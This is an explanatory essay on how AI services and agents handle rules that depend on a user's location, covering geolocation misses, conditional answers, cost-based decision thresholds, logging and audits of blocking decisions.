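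A company that applies the strictest rule everywhere doesn't have to locate anyone. In the example with 1,000,000 users, it would restrict all 960,000 people outside the state to catch the 8,000 whom the lookup missed. That is disproportionate for a ban but sensible for a one-line disclosure. Critics object that this approach lets one legislature decide for people who never voted for it. The objection is serious when people lose something they value and much less so when they read one extra sentence, so a company should decide for each rule whether to apply it everywhere.

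It may also be unclear which rule is strictest. As Bluesky describes it, Mississippi's law requires a platform to record which users are children, whereas in Britain the company avoids finding out. A company can't follow both approaches everywhere. Mississippi's law requires more checking but the British arrangement collects less data, so a company that wants to apply the stricter one must first decide whether "stricter" refers to children's safety or to privacy.

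Asking a user where she is works badly if she loses something by telling the truth, as the false birthdays show. A company can reduce the problem by requesting her phone's location instead. Bluesky cleverly seems to have shown its location dialog only to people it had already blocked. In the example, 39,680 people would see such a request instead of all 1,000,000, and the 7,680 who were elsewhere could share their location and get back in. The 8,000 people the lookup missed would never see the dialog, so it would correct over-blocking without reducing evasion. A few residents might also get in by faking their location.

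The question also has to match the law. "Are you in Utah right now?" suits Utah's chatbot law but not Australia's age limit.

A conditional answer gives the law for each likely place and lets the user pick. If a tenant mentions council tax but not where she lives, a chatbot can explain the notice her landlord must give in England and add that Scotland and Wales have different rules. Such answers can become long and evasive, and the user may not know which part applies to her. The chatbot should mention only places where the answer differs, and describe the deciding fact in plain words, such as "the country where the flat is".

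Conditional answers don't work when the law restricts the service itself. If Illinois prohibits AI therapy, a chatbot can't comply by writing "if you aren't in Illinois" and then providing therapy to everyone. Conditional answers don't work for purchases either, since an agent can't make a purchase conditional on its user turning out to live in Germany. But the agent can sometimes reserve the item or choose a refundable option, which gives the user time to correct a mistake.

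Handing the decision to a person is slow and expensive. If 5% of the 39,680 blocked users asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 330 hours of staff time. A reviewer with only the same database entry would do no better than the software. Reviews are worth the staff time when the reviewer can obtain new information, such as a lease or an explanation of a long trip. For an agent, the best person to ask is usually its principal, who knows where she lives and can answer in seconds.

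### How sure a company needs to be

A company can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the rule covers a user. Let B be the cost of applying it to someone it doesn't cover, and M the cost of missing someone it does. Applying the rule has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, and not applying it has an expected cost of p × M. Applying it is therefore cheaper when:

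p > B / (B + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the company should apply the rule when p is above 50%. If missing someone the rule covers is nine times as harmful as applying it unnecessarily, the threshold falls to 10%. If applying the rule unnecessarily does almost no harm, as with a disclosure, the threshold is close to zero and the company should apply the rule to everyone.

In the state example, a user has an 81% chance of being in the restricted state if the database places them there, and a 0.8% chance if it places them elsewhere. Any threshold between those two figures blocks only the users whom the database places in the state. The company should block the whole country only if a miss is more than about 119 times as bad as a wrongful block. It should block nobody if a wrongful block is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a miss. Between those extremes, the company can improve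 its decisions only by getting better evidence.

The formula also works for milder steps, with p as the chance that the step is needed. For example, the tenant mentions council tax, which England, Scotland and Wales all charge. About 87% of the people in those three countries live in England, so there is roughly a 13% chance that English law doesn't apply to her.

Suppose relying on the wrong law would cost her £900, and one tenant in ten would rely on the answer without checking. If she lives in Scotland or Wales, leaving out the condition costs £90 on average. If she doesn't, including it takes time and patience worth perhaps £1. The chance that she lives in Scotland or Wales is above the threshold of 1 / (1 + 90), or 1.1%, so the chatbot should answer conditionally. If she then mentions that her flat is in Salford, the chance that she needs the Scottish or Welsh rule falls almost to zero,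 and the chatbot can give only the English rule.

Suppose an agent is about to order a €400 coat from a shop in New York. The shop sells to Germans in euros and accepts returns only where the law requires them. The user has told the agent she'll return the coat if it doesn't fit. She wants it delivered to Berlin, but her card and phone number are American. The agent's developer estimates an 80% chance that she lives in Germany and has a fourteen-day right to withdraw from the purchase, and a 20% chance that she is only visiting and has no such right.

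If there is an even chance that the coat won't fit, buying it without asking costs a visitor €200 on average. Asking a German resident an unnecessary question costs about €2 of her time. The agent should therefore ask if the chance that the user is a visitor is above 2 / (2 + 200), or about 1%. Here the chance is 20%, so it should ask. For a €10 phone case, the average loss would be €5 and the threshold 29%, so the agent should buy it without asking. If the shop took returns from everyone, the user's country wouldn't matter to this decision.

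All these figures are guesses, and the result can change greatly depending on whose losses the company counts. If it counts a possible $10,000 penalty for every miss and only $10 of lost revenue for every wrongful block, its threshold would be 0.1%, low enough to justify blocking the whole country in the state example. That calculation overstates the risk, because regulators don't punish every miss and some laws require only reasonable effort. It also ignores the blocked person's loss, which could be worth far more than $10 to someone using a chatbot to cope with anxiety.

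A company that knows a user is in the state must apply the state's rule, and can't treat that duty as a price it may choose to pay. If it doesn't know, it will make some mistakes whatever it does, but a stated threshold at least lets a regulator see which ones it chose to risk. The percentages it compares with that threshold also have to match how often users really are in the state, and a language model's stated confidence usually doesn't.

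### What to log, and where each failure shows up

For every decision that depends on location, the company should record:

- which version of which rule it applied, and the fact that rule depends on;
- each piece of evidence, with its source and date, including the database version and any VPN label;
- the estimated probability and the threshold;
- what the service did and what it told the user;
- any appeal, the new evidence and the result.

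An agent's log should also show the principal's country, how the agent learned it, which terms the agent accepted and whether the principal approved the action.

The location log can show that a user was in Utah without storing coordinates. It could hold "in Utah: yes", the time, the method ("phone position") and a date for deleting the entry. Similarly, when an age check runs on the user's device, some services in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) receive only a pass or fail result, the time and the method.

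| Failure | Complaints | Appeals | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company blocks someone who is elsewhere | Many, often on the first day | A phone position or a lease shows the error | In the state example, about 190 in a sample of 1,000 blocked users |
| The database misses someone in the state | Few, and seldom from her | None | About 8 in a sample of 1,000 users whom it places elsewhere |
| Someone uses a VPN to escape the rule | Perhaps from a parent or regulator | None, unless he lies to get back in | Accounts that move to another state in the week the block starts |
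| A chatbot answers under the wrong law | Late, after the user has relied on it | A request for a correction | The same question with different locations gets the wrong answers |
| An agent buys on the wrong terms | When the shop refuses a refund | A disputed card payment | The country in the log doesn't match the principal's |

Complaints come almost entirely from people the company blocked. People who escape a rule they dislike have no reason to report it, and people who miss out on a protection may not know it exists. A company that adjusts its system only in response to complaints will therefore keep loosening it.

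Counting successful appeals also understates the problem. If 5% of the 7,680 wrongly blocked users appealed and all of them won, the company would reverse 384 of its 39,680 blocks. It might conclude that about 1% of its blocks are wrong, when the true figure is about 19%.

The company can audit the system with users who have agreed to share their phone's position. It should sample both the people it blocks and the people it doesn't, but the second sample must be much larger because misses are rare among the many users the database places elsewhere. The company should also report mobile connections separately and send testers to border towns, since a national average could hide a gateway that puts thousands of people in the wrong state.

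A fall in traffic from the restricted place is weak evidence that a block works. Ofcom reports that estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult services in Britain fell by about a third after age checks began, but its data leaves out people who connected to a VPN before they started browsing. An AI company could partly fill this gap by checking whether accounts with a long history in the restricted place now connect from elsewhere at the same hours as before. Some of those people will have moved, so the pattern justifies asking them for evidence but not closing their accounts.

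A successful appeal should last longer than one session. If a woman in Memphis proves that she isn't in Mississippi and the company corrects only that day's result, her carrier's gateway may get her blocked again the next day. The company can store "outside Mississippi" on her account with an expiry date and delete the evidence she sent.
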